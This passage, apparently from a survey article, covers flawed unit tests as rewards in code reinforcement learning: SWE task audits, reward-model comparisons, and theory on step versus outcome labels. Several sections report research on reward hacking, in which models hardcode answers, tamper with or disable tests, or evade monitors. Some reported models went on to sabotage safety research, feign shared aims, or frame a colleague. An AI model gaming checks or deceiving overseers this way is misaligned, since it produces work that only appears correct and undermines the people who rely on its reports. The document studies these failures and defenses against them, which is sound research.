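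Running the code proves that the tests reject a patch, but whether the patch is reasonable is a matter of judgment. Two of the researchers therefore checked a sample of assertions without knowing the models' verdicts. Both agreed with the models on 33 of 45 flagged assertions. One researcher objected to three of the 30 assertions that the models had not flagged, and the other objected to one.

To find false positives, the researchers examined patches that passed. They counted a patch as wrong only if both models judged it wrong and a short script confirmed that it had broken something. The script had to give the same result on the original software and the correctly patched version, but a different result on the new patch. By this strict rule, 26% of the 1,854 passing patches were wrong. The evidence was inconclusive for another 37%.

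### Unsolved tasks are often faulty

False negatives, where a test rejects a correct patch, were far more common in tasks that the model never solved. Qwen3.5-9B made eight attempts at each task in a training set of 512. Of the tasks it never solved, 74% had a test that rejected correct patches and that the researchers failed to repair, compared with 20% of the tasks it solved in some attempts. The shares were similar in human labels from an earlier project, at 61% and 21%.

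A task that the model never solves may be faulty rather than difficult, so the common practice of treating a success rate of zero as a sign of difficulty may be unreliable. Removing these tasks does not solve the problem, because a group in which every patch fails provides no training signal for GRPO. Faulty tasks that were never solved made up 11% of all groups but less than 1% of the groups whose patches received different rewards. The harm comes from faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves, which supplied 19.5% of the groups that affected training.

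For example, one issue called for a warning when users pass raw JSON text to a function but didn't specify the wording. All eight patches in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence from the original patch passed, and four others failed only because their wording differed. GRPO therefore reinforced the wording of the warning instead of the solution to the issue.

### Training on audited tasks

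Zhang and colleagues built four sets of 512 tasks and trained Qwen3.5-9B on each set three times:

- **Original:** tasks with their original issues and tests.
- **Filtered:** the same set, with the never-solved tasks replaced by tasks that the model sometimes solved.
- **Audited:** tasks that had passed the audit, matched to the original set in difficulty. Only 42 had a repaired description, so the comparison is mainly about removing faulty tasks.
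- **Audited, extra tests:** the audited set with 493 new tests, made from the scripts that had exposed wrong patches. They covered 143 of the tasks.

The table gives average scores on held-out tasks from two benchmarks and the average reward during training, all in percent.

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 53.8 | – |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 | 52.1 |
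| Filtered | 61.3 | 51.4 | 60.6 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 | 57.8 |
| Audited, extra tests | 62.6 | 57.3 | – |

The audit added 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other, while the filter helped on one and hurt on the other. These differences are uncertain because there were only three runs per set. Averaged over both benchmarks, every audited run gained more than every original run, which would happen one time in 20 if the audit made no difference.

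The gain may come from removing misleading tests. It may also come from the hard tasks in the audited set being solvable, which let the model eventually learn from more of them. Tasks that the model could not solve before training supplied 6.9% of the useful groups in the audited set and 2.6% in the original set. The experiment cannot separate the two effects.

The extra tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches that had passed, but they made no clear difference. This is surprising given the finding that false positives can stall training or make it collapse, while false negatives mainly slow it. Zhang and colleagues cite *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* for that finding. Most false positives remained, however, which may explain the result. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so a model that learned to write fewer might not score higher.

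### Why the training reward is a poor guide

The filtered set had the highest training reward but the smallest average gain on the benchmarks. One reason is that its tasks were easier. Another problem is that the suspect tests themselves determine the reward. If c is the share of patches that are correct, the average binary reward is

average reward = c × true positive rate + (1 − c) × (1 − true negative rate)

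If half of the patches are correct and the true positive rate is 0.95, a true negative rate of 0.90 gives an average reward of 0.525. Weaker tests with a true negative rate of 0.70 raise the average to 0.625, although the patches are no better.

The extra tests had the opposite effect, lowering the training reward by about 13 points on the 143 tasks they covered. When the researchers applied these tests to patches from the audited runs that had trained without them, the reward fell by about as much. In the two runs they could compare, the model trained with the extra tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often. The lower reward therefore came almost entirely from stricter grading.

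### Back to contest problems

False negatives on contest problems usually come from invalid test inputs, wrong expected outputs, or missing checkers for problems with several right answers. They rarely come from requirements missing from the problem statement, which normally determines which outputs are correct. The remedy is usually to repair the tests, whereas Zhang and colleagues repaired the task descriptions, so the figures of 55% and 74% do not carry over to contest problems.

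The effect of these errors on training does carry over, because it follows from how GRPO works. A contest problem whose suite rejects every correct program may look very hard, as thousands of problems in CodeContests would. With the binary reward, such a problem mostly wastes computing time. A suite does more harm if it accepts only some correct programs, or accepts a wrong one such as program C, and a filter based on success rates keeps such problems. Li and colleagues' probe avoided the first kind of fault because it used only problems with a known passing program.

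Tests for contest problems are also easier to audit. Many of these problems have several known correct programs, so developers can look for tests on which those programs disagree. A reference program can also supply the output for any new valid input, which makes it easier to add tests that catch wrong programs the suite would otherwise accept, whether the model finds the gaps by chance or learns to exploit them. RobustTests added tests for every training problem and gained 2.4 points over CodeContests+ with the same binary reward. The extra tests for SWE-Gym covered only about a quarter of the tasks, so their lack of a clear effect is weak evidence against stricter suites for contest problems.

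## Models that pass the tests without solving the problem

A test suite that accepts wrong programs does more damage once a model learns to write them. Training reinforces whatever earns the reward, so a model that exploits a gap in the tests by accident can learn to do so regularly. This is called reward hacking, and with unit tests it takes three main forms.

A program can pass by fitting the visible cases, for example by storing the answers for "hannah", "abc" and the other test words of the palindrome problem. It can also pass because weak tests miss its errors, as program B would in a suite without "iiiiiii". Or the model can tamper with the checker by changing the expected answers or the code that compares them with the program's output. Stored answers and altered checkers are fairly clear cases of gaming the tests, but a program that passes because of a gap in the tests may just be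 a failed attempt at a real solution.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) examined finished coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for hardcoded answers, rules of thumb submitted in place of general solutions, and changes to the checker. Each agent received 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, along with test files it could read and edit. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the agents hardcoded answers in only 4 of 435 attempts. Anthropic's agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, submitted a rule of thumb on 30 problems, while the other two did so once between them. In the one case where an agent altered the checker, its program was correct anyway.

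The other nine problems had tests that rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's rules. The agents hardcoded answers in 9 of 27 attempts at these problems. The sample is small, but it suggests that a faulty test can encourage cheating as well as add noise, because it may be impossible to pass honestly.

### Countdown-Code

In most training, the test suite is the only measure of correctness, so nobody can count how often a model passes without solving the problem. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limitation with a task based on an arithmetic game. The player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. For example, 2, 3 and 7 can make 27 as (2 + 7) × 3.

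The model receives two files. One contains the numbers, the target and an empty space for the answer, and the other contains the test. The model can rewrite both, so it can also pass by changing the problem or disabling the test. The researchers record two results for each attempt:

rewarded success = 1 if the test passes in the form the model left it, otherwise 0

true success = 1 if the answer solves the original problem, otherwise 0

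Training uses only rewarded success and a small reward for the right format. An attempt with a rewarded success of 1 and a true success of 0 counts as reward hacking.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with GRPO, without any preparation. Two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to pass the tests without solving the problem, while the other six got better at the game.

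They then took the models that had not learned to hack and fine-tuned them on solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, before reinforcement learning. They had collected about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. But o4-mini had sometimes tampered with the test when it could not find an answer. These solutions also passed, and made up about 1.2% of the data, or fewer than 200 examples.

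At first, the fine-tuned models still almost never hacked. During reinforcement learning, several began to hack, some within 100 updates, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking in 96% of its attempts. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the same examples but stayed near zero.

The best evidence that these few examples mattered is that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly hacked at all, and solved about 78% of the problems, after the same fine-tuning without them and the same reinforcement learning. In another experiment, the researchers kept the data at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. All three small models tested began hacking later with 5% than with 10% or 20%.

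This problem could affect any dataset built from a stronger model's work, including the correction records in CodeSeq. Keeping only solutions that pass the tests removes genuine attempts that failed, but it leaves in solutions that passed without solving the problem.

The examples also influenced how the models hacked. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had learned from o4-mini's solutions, nearly always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered hacking by itself, changed the target to a number it could reach.

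### Spread to ordinary programming

Khalifa and colleagues next gave the trained models HumanEval problems, showing up to three tests for each and hiding the rest. They used a language model, GPT-5-nano, to classify every program that passed the visible tests as a hack or not. The share of hacks among these programs rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. They found a similar pattern with lower rates on LeetCode problems.

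These models had mostly attacked the test in the arithmetic game, but on HumanEval they hardcoded the visible answers. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit rewards rather than a single trick. That is plausible, but long training on an arithmetic game could also make a model worse at programming. Fewer genuine solutions would then pass the visible tests, which would raise the share of hacks among passing solutions even if the number of hacks stayed the same.

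### What reduced the hacking

The researchers tried several countermeasures on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All of them brought hacking below 20%, but they affected true success very differently.

| Countermeasure | True success during training |
|---|---|
| Removing hacks from the fine-tuning data | Rose to about 78%, the highest |
| Reducing the reward for detected hacks | Recovered and kept improving |
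| Mild instruction not to change the tests | Settled near 40% |
| Strict instruction not to change the tests | Fell to zero |
| Telling the model to hack during training, then removing that instruction | Fell early and partly recovered |

The penalty reduces the reward for a hack from 1 to 1 − p, where p is 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. Even with the largest penalty, a hack earns 0.25, which is more than the 0 for an honest failure. If a group contains only hacks and honest failures, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the penalty, much as it canceled the extra reward for hard problems in CodeSeq.

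The size of the penalty matters only when the group also contains real solutions. In a group of two real solutions, two hacks and four failures, each hack gets an advantage of 0.70 if the penalty p is 0.25 and −0.15 if p is 0.75. This agrees with the finding that larger penalties worked better. It also suggests that the method needs a model that can already solve a fair share of the problems, unless the penalty is greater than 1.

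Training with penalties also reduced hacking on other benchmarks. With the largest penalty, the hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. But penalties require a way to detect hacks. A simple file comparison reveals every hack in Countdown-Code, but it would miss a program with stored answers, which leaves the test files unchanged.

### An audit of real training environments

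*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines software-repair tasks to find out how often realistic tests reward wrong work. Rajan calls a task "hackable" if its tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the reference fix. One language model writes patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Another writes a script that runs each passing patch and the reference fix on the same inputs.

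The share of tasks that can be hacked depends on the attacker as well as on the tests. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified were hackable (22.4%). The June version reported 28.6% because it counted three tasks in which the supposed hack was the correct fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%, but that attacker saw up to 30 lines of the reference fix, which a model in training would not see. Without those lines, the figure was 32.0%.

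A patch can also differ from the reference without being wrong. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 with the excerpt.

Rajan then applied the comparison to the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B. The model's developers had fine-tuned it on 5,016 trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task), keeping each one because its patch passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the reference fixes, and 19.4% behaved differently on an input that the issue describes.

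This figure is an upper limit on the wrong fixes that the comparison found, because many of the differences were harmless, such as a different order of results. In 15 cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. A language model reviewed the differences and labeled 6.9% of the 873 patches wrong, and a second review by another model gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No person checked these labels. Some of the wrong patches detected the exact case in the test, while others were incomplete repairs.

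These rates are above the 1.2% that was enough to start hacking in Countdown-Code, but they are not directly comparable because the Countdown-Code examples were all clear hacks, and an incomplete repair may not teach a model to look for loopholes. Rajan did not test whether the data had this effect.

Adding tests can block these hacks, but language models often write bad ones. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the hacks and ran them on the reference fixes. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the correct fix. A model judge was also unreliable at assessing whether the tests worked. In one run that skipped the check against reference fixes, the judge rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

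Later results were better because Rajan ran each test and kept it only if the reference fix passed and the wrong fix failed. By November, 290 of the 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM data had such a test.

### Misbehavior outside programming

Reward hacking could also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, using coding environments from the company's training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe two versions of the experiment. The model learned about possible hacks from the prompt in one version and from synthetic documents earlier in training in the other. Models that learned to hack went on to misbehave on evaluations unrelated to the coding tasks.

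*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) lists some of the effects that the Anthropic team reported: the models reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. The most reliable remedy was a training prompt that described hacking as acceptable. With that prompt, the models still hacked but did not develop the wider misbehavior.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four openly available models. When the prompt described the hacks, all four learned to use them, but wider misbehavior was inconsistent. In one of the worst runs, which used the synthetic documents, a model misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across six evaluations. Most of this came from one evaluation, in which the model framed a colleague for wrongdoing 65% of the time. The average for the other five was about 2%.

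Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so only a hack could earn the reward. Misbehavior rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. A prompt that called hacking acceptable kept misbehavior close to the level of models that had never hacked. Golechha and colleagues, in contrast, had found no measurable benefit from such prompts. Teaching the same idea through synthetic documents before training made the later misbehavior worse.

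The earlier paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of reward hacking and a version of its o3-mini that also reward hacked. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation, though they showed some misaligned behavior on others.

Wider misbehavior is therefore possible but far from automatic, and it varies with the model and the evaluation. In both replications, the models were also told about the hacks beforehand, so the results provide little evidence about a model that finds a gap in a contest problem's tests by chance.

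### Defenses in the Beam model

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the company Reflection published in November, describes several defenses that Reflection used while training a large coding model. It used them together and does not report how much hacking each one prevents, but other experiments give some idea of their limits.

Hidden tests are the simplest defense, because a program that stores the visible answers will usually fail on new inputs. But they do not catch a shortcut that also works on the hidden cases. In the *EvilGenie* experiments, Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and three of Claude's rule-of-thumb programs still passed every test. Some honest programs also failed a hidden test because they were too slow or missed a special case, so failing one does not prove that a program is a hack.

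Reflection also grades submissions in a separate environment, so changes the model makes to its own workspace do not affect the checker. This stops many kinds of interference, but not hardcoding. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues trained four models with a weak checker and then graded their programs with a strict, isolated one. The strict checker blocked the known methods of interference, but the Qwen models still passed some problems, mainly by hardcoding test cases.

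For software-repair tasks, a judge model reads every submission that passes, and any that it identifies as a hack gets a reward of 0. How well this works depends largely on how hard the hacks are to detect. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 missed none of the confirmed hacks on problems with sound tests. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on 517 synthetic coding sessions, of which about half were harmless and the rest contained much subtler hacks. The best judge scored 63% when it compared several sessions and 45% when it saw one at a time. These scores are averages of two F1 scores, which account for both missed hacks and false alarms, and random guessing would score about 50%. Judges did worst on hacks that they could recognize only by understanding the context.

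A judge that works well before training may also become less reliable, because models can learn to evade a monitor that penalizes them, as Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*.

For tasks in a command-line environment, Reflection used an adversarial agent to look for ways to get the reward without a correct solution, and removed every task on which the agent succeeded. Xiaomi used a similar agent for *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), but repaired the environments and repeated the search until the agent found no more hacks. A weak agent can miss hackable tasks. In Rajan's audit, a stronger attacker found more than twice as many as a weaker one. Reflection also removed tasks when the model discovered new loopholes during training.

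### Whether finer feedback makes gaming easier

Wong and colleagues compared the binary reward with the pass-rate reward in a setting where Qwen3-4B could overwrite the tests for LeetCode problems. Hacking became established slightly later with the pass-rate reward, but the difference was not statistically significant. By the end of training, models hacked about equally often under the two rewards.

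They attribute the small delay to the group's higher average reward. If program A in the palindrome example were a hack that disabled the tests, partial credit for the other programs would reduce its advantage from 1.73 to 1.00. The hack would still have the highest reward in its group, so training would still reinforce it.

This experiment is evidence against the idea that partial credit prevents models from interfering with the checker, and it gives no sign that partial credit encourages them to. It doesn't show whether the same is true of storing answers, because overwriting the tests earned full credit under both rewards. With the pass-rate reward, but not the binary one, a model could in principle memorize a problem's answers one test at a time over many attempts and earn slightly more reward for each. This is a concern, but it remains a conjecture.

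The evidence of gaming is stronger when the extra credit does not depend on correct output, and when a learned model scores the steps. The Lua programs that printed a fixed text to earn the reward for running without errors are an example of the first case. For the second, *ScalePRM* (2025) found that models wrote more and more steps when the reward included the average score of their steps. When another version of the reward divided by the number of steps, the model reduced its solutions to a single step. *Stop Summation* (2025) also reports solutions reduced to one very long step, as well as irrelevant answers such as "Thank you."

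In these cases, the models exploited either errors in the step scores or the way the rewards combined them. Tests for individual functions do not rely on scores from a learned model, but a few small tests for one function may be easier to fit than a large suite for the whole program. STEP-KTODER limits this risk by labeling a fixed set of programs before training, so the model cannot adjust its programs to the tests as it learns. *SciWalker* rewards each step during training, which gives the model more opportunity to make such adjustments, but its results do not show whether this happened.

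## Tests compared with human labels and learned reward models

People can also judge a model's solution by reading it and marking its mistakes, or a second model can learn to predict a verdict without running the code. The best-known comparisons of human labels for each step with checks of the final answer come from mathematics, where matching that answer to the known one takes the place of running tests.

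### Human labels on mathematics problems

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which people found at least one wrong step. For example, one solution to a problem about face masks contained the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer, 12.

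For outcome supervision, the model generated many solutions and was trained on those with the right final answer. For process supervision, it was trained to imitate solutions that people had written, which gave it guidance on every step. People also marked the first major mistake in the model's own solutions. Steps before the mistake were labeled correct and the rest incorrect, which gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The researchers trained a process reward model (PRM) on these labels, and an outcome reward model (ORM) to predict only whether the final answer would be right.

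For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. The table gives the error rates in percent.

| Training | Choice of solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
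| Imitation of human solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation of human solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the ORM | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the PRM | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

With a majority vote, the two kinds of training led to similar final-answer errors, but the model that learned only from final answers had a much higher trace error. However, this compares imitation with practice rather than two kinds of labels. Comparing the process reward model (PRM) with the outcome reward model (ORM) is a better test of the human step labels, and the two performed almost equally well. People checked 200 solutions per model, so the difference between trace errors of 4.4% and 3.5% is about two solutions.

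The ORM did so well because it had learned to recognize wrong steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels, which it was trained to predict, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that checking the steps is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may not hold in other fields, where a wrong step is less likely to spoil the result than in mathematics.

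Lightman and colleagues collected about 80 times as many labels, on harder problems from the MATH dataset. Labelers marked each step of a solution as positive, neutral or negative and, in the main phase, stopped at the first negative step. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 trial questions. The researchers mostly gave them solutions that the current process reward model (PRM) rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM must have missed a mistake in each one. The final training set had 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

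The process reward model (PRM) estimates the probability that each step is correct, and these probabilities are multiplied to score the solution. Ten steps with a probability of 0.95 each give a score of 0.60. Choosing among many solutions from a version of GPT-4, the PRM selected a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it selected a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

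The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues added a controlled experiment with smaller models. To save money, they used the large PRM instead of human labelers. They trained reward models on the same solutions, using either the large PRM's labels for each step, its single label for each whole solution, or a check of the final answer. Step labels worked best at every amount of data. The final-answer check worked worst, partly because it accepts solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

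These results seem to conflict with the near tie on GSM8K. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of data, because in their experiment a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels. But they used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so their results do not show that step labels make a better reward for reinforcement learning.

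Human labels have since lost some of their advantage. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) compared many judges on ProcessBench, where a judge must identify the first mistake in a solution or report that there is none. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues scored 56.5 out of 100. Two PRMs trained on labels from sampled continuations scored 26.6 and 28.9, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.4 without any special training. The judges differ in size and age, so these scores don't cleanly rank the types of label, but they suggest that a strong general model can now find mistakes better than a small model trained on the human labels of 2023.

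### What outcome labels cost in theory

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) examines how much more data a learner needs if it sees only outcomes. In the paper's setting, a solution has H steps, each with a reward. Process data contains all H rewards, while outcome data contains only their sum.

The individual rewards can often be recovered from the sums, just as a shopper could work out the price of each item from enough receipts that show only totals. The method uses half of the data to find step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. It then fills in the missing rewards in the other half and passes the result to any learning method that needs step rewards.

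This works only if the data has good coverage, which means that it contains enough of the steps that a better solver would take. Suppose a solution has ten steps with two options each, and the old solver chose at random. The right option for each step then appears in half of the solutions, so a perfect solver would take each right step twice as often as the old one did. The coverage number C is the largest such ratio, here 2. The complete right solution is much rarer, at one in 1,024. Researchers had feared that learning from outcomes would depend on this second number, but Jia and colleagues proved that C is enough:

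error ≤ constant × H^1.5 × √(C × log(M / δ) / n)

The error is the difference between a solver's true average reward and the average calculated from the recovered step rewards. Here n is the number of solutions in the data, M is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. For a fixed error, n grows polynomially with the number of steps H, as H³, so doubling the steps requires eight times as much data. If the requirement depended on complete solutions instead, it could double with every added step.

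In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (June 2026), Ren and Xie calculated more exactly how much extra data a learner needs when it has only outcome data. The number of solutions needed grows as H⁴ with outcome data and as H³ with step rewards, where H is the number of steps in a solution. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner would need ten times as many ten-step solutions with outcome data. They also proved that no method can avoid the extra factor of H.

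Both results require the outcome to be the sum of the step rewards. Ren and Xie also considered tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, which makes the outcome the product of the steps. In the worst case, the amount of data needed then doubles with each additional step, even with good coverage. For 20 steps, a learner may need more than 260,000 solutions to come within 0.125 of the best possible success rate. The problem is like opening a lock with 20 switches, because every wrong combination gives the same result. Step labels would reveal the right position of each switch.

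The binary reward is closer to the product than to the sum, because one wrong line can make a program fail. The pass-rate reward is a sum, but over tests rather than steps. The positive theorems therefore do not apply directly to case-level feedback. The negative theorem describes a worst case, and real programming is somewhat easier because most problems have many correct programs and a trained model guesses far better than chance.

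These theorems concern the number of examples needed, not the cost of labeling them or the computing time. They apply to learning from a fixed dataset, while a model trained with GRPO keeps writing new programs. They also assume that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the learner can find the best one, which nobody can guarantee for a large neural network.

Coverage is also a problem for language models, because the situation before each step usually includes all the text so far. Two solutions that diverge therefore never reach the same situation again. The coverage number for the last step is then as large as for the whole solution, which can make the guarantees useless for both process and outcome data. The theory weakens the argument that step labels are necessary in principle, but it doesn't show that a model will learn as well without them.

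Jia and colleagues also proved that, for step rewards that come from sampled continuations, the change in the chance of success that a step causes can serve as an ideal reward, while the chance of success itself can lead to a worse solver. This fits Gan and colleagues' finding that labels worked better when they recorded whether a step had lowered the success rate.

### Learning to check steps from outcomes alone

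In September 2026, Fan and colleagues based a training method called TIPS on the ORM's tendency to check steps. TIPS trains a judge rather than the model that writes the solutions. The judge reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step as right or wrong, and gives a verdict on the whole solution. The reward is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, so the step labels don't affect it. GRPO still reinforces the entire response, including the reasoning, and a judge that checks the steps carefully should reach the correct verdict more often.

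With only 3,200 labeled solutions, this raised the ProcessBench scores of two versions of Qwen3-4B, from 63.8 to 77.7 and from 60.3 to 85.2. By the end of the first pass through the data, the first version had gained 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning, but only 0.7 when it had to give its labels immediately.

Fan and colleagues support the method with an inequality from information theory:

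information about the steps ≥ difficulty − error − looseness

All four quantities are in bits. The left side is how much information the written reasoning contains about which steps are right. Difficulty is how uncertain the correct verdict is before the judge starts reasoning, and error depends on how often the judge's verdicts are wrong. Looseness is how uncertain the outcome would still be to someone who knew which steps were right. If the difficulty is 1 bit, the judge is wrong 10% of the time (an error of 0.47 bits) and the looseness is 0.2 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.2 = 0.33 bits about the steps.

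That guarantee is modest because a verdict has only two possible values, so the difficulty can never exceed 1 bit, whereas finding the first mistake among ten steps can take about 3.5 bits. The evidence that the judge finds the faulty step therefore comes from the experiments, not from the inequality.

The method should fail under four conditions:

- The judge can guess the verdict without checking the steps.
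- Training does not make its verdicts more accurate.
- The outcome depends only loosely on the steps.
- The model is too weak to reason faithfully about them.

Some of this happened in the experiments. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at judging outcomes, but its ability to find mistakes peaked early and then declined. On tool-use tasks, the average gains were only 2.5 to 5.4 points, perhaps because an agent can fail by leaving out a necessary action without taking any clearly wrong step. Programs can fail in the same way, as program B does by omitting the case of repeated letters. Fan and colleagues did not test the method on programming.

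### AceCoder's reward model

Test results can supply the labels for training a reward model on programs. In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used them to train a reward model that scores a whole program without running it.

The researchers started from about 124,000 entries in existing Python datasets. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each one as a clear programming question and wrote around 20 tests for it. Many of these tests were wrong, so the researchers had a stronger programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, write one program per question and deleted every test that the program failed. They also removed questions with fewer than five remaining tests, which left 87,149 questions with about 16 tests each.

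This filter assumes that the stronger model's program is right. If that model had written program C for the palindrome problem, the filter would have deleted the correct test for "abc" and kept the four tests that program C passes. Still, when the reward model chose the best of 16 programs from Llama-3.1-8B, filtering the tests raised the average score on several benchmarks from 45.2 to 47.7.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B then wrote 16 programs for each question. Zeng and colleagues paired a better program with a worse one if they met three conditions:

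- The better program passed more than 80% of the tests.
- Its pass rate was more than 40 percentage points higher than that of the worse one.
- The worse program passed at least one test, since a pass rate of 0 often came from a small syntax error or a missing package.

The reward model learned from about 300,000 such pairs. It gives each program a score, and training adjusts the scores to make the observed preferences more likely under the Bradley–Terry model:

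P(program 1 is better) = σ(score 1 − score 2)

The function σ turns the difference into a probability, so a lead of 2 points gives a probability of 0.88. The original pass rates are no longer needed once the pairs exist.

The choice of pairs determines what the reward model can learn. In the palindrome example, programs A to D have pass rates of 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and only A and D form a valid pair. The reward model would learn that a correct program is better than one that always prints 0, but this problem would not teach it to prefer A to the nearly correct programs B and C.

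Zeng and colleagues then trained three models with this reward model and, separately, with the binary reward from the tests. The table gives average scores over nine benchmark results.

| Starting model | Before training | Reward model | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |

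Tests and the reward model worked about equally well for models that had already learned to follow instructions, but tests were clearly better for the base model. Training with the reward model lowered the base model's LiveCodeBench score from 28.7 to 25.7, while training with the tests left it almost unchanged at 28.5. Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking. Another possible cause is that the reward model was trained on programs by the Instruct version and scored the base model's programs inaccurately. The same reward model was also unstable in VeRPO's multi-turn experiment.

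### Reward models that replace the tests

A year later, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, reported a reward model that did better than tests. They first trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 problems with carefully checked tests. They then trained the reward model on the programs from this run, so its training data included the mistakes that a model makes at different stages of reinforcement learning.

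Zhu and colleagues counted a program as good if it passed every test and as bad otherwise. In the palindrome example, this produces the pairs A–B, A–C and A–D, including the near misses that AceCoder's rule leaves out. They found that a rule like AceCoder's gave worse results. Their bad examples also included correct-looking programs that solved a different problem, so that the reward model could not ignore the question.

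Two safeguards make the reward harder to exploit. An answer must contain exactly one block of code, and the code must have valid syntax. The reward is then

reward = ln(1 + e^score) if the answer meets both conditions

reward = 0 otherwise

The logarithm keeps the reward for valid code above 0. Without it, a valid program with a score of −3 would earn less than broken code.

The table shows average scores on four benchmarks after training on the DeepCoder problems. Skywork is a general reward model, not one made for code.

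| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| Tests (binary reward) | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| Skywork | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCoder's reward model | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

Only CodeScaler did better than the tests. Zhu and colleagues credit its finer scores, which can rank two programs that both fail. But CodeScaler also learned from tests, and from a whole reinforcement learning run before the one in the table, while the binary-reward run had no earlier run to draw on.

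CodeScaler also did better than the tests, by 0.6 to 2.2 points, on KodCode and rStar-Coder, two larger collections with machine-made tests. This comparison is uneven too, because the reward model had learned from DeepCoder's better tests. It still shows that such models can carry the knowledge in good tests over to problems that have poor tests or none. When Zhu and colleagues added about 20,000 synthetic problems and trained Qwen3-8B without running any tests, its average rose slightly further, to 39.60, while Skywork's run on the same problems collapsed.

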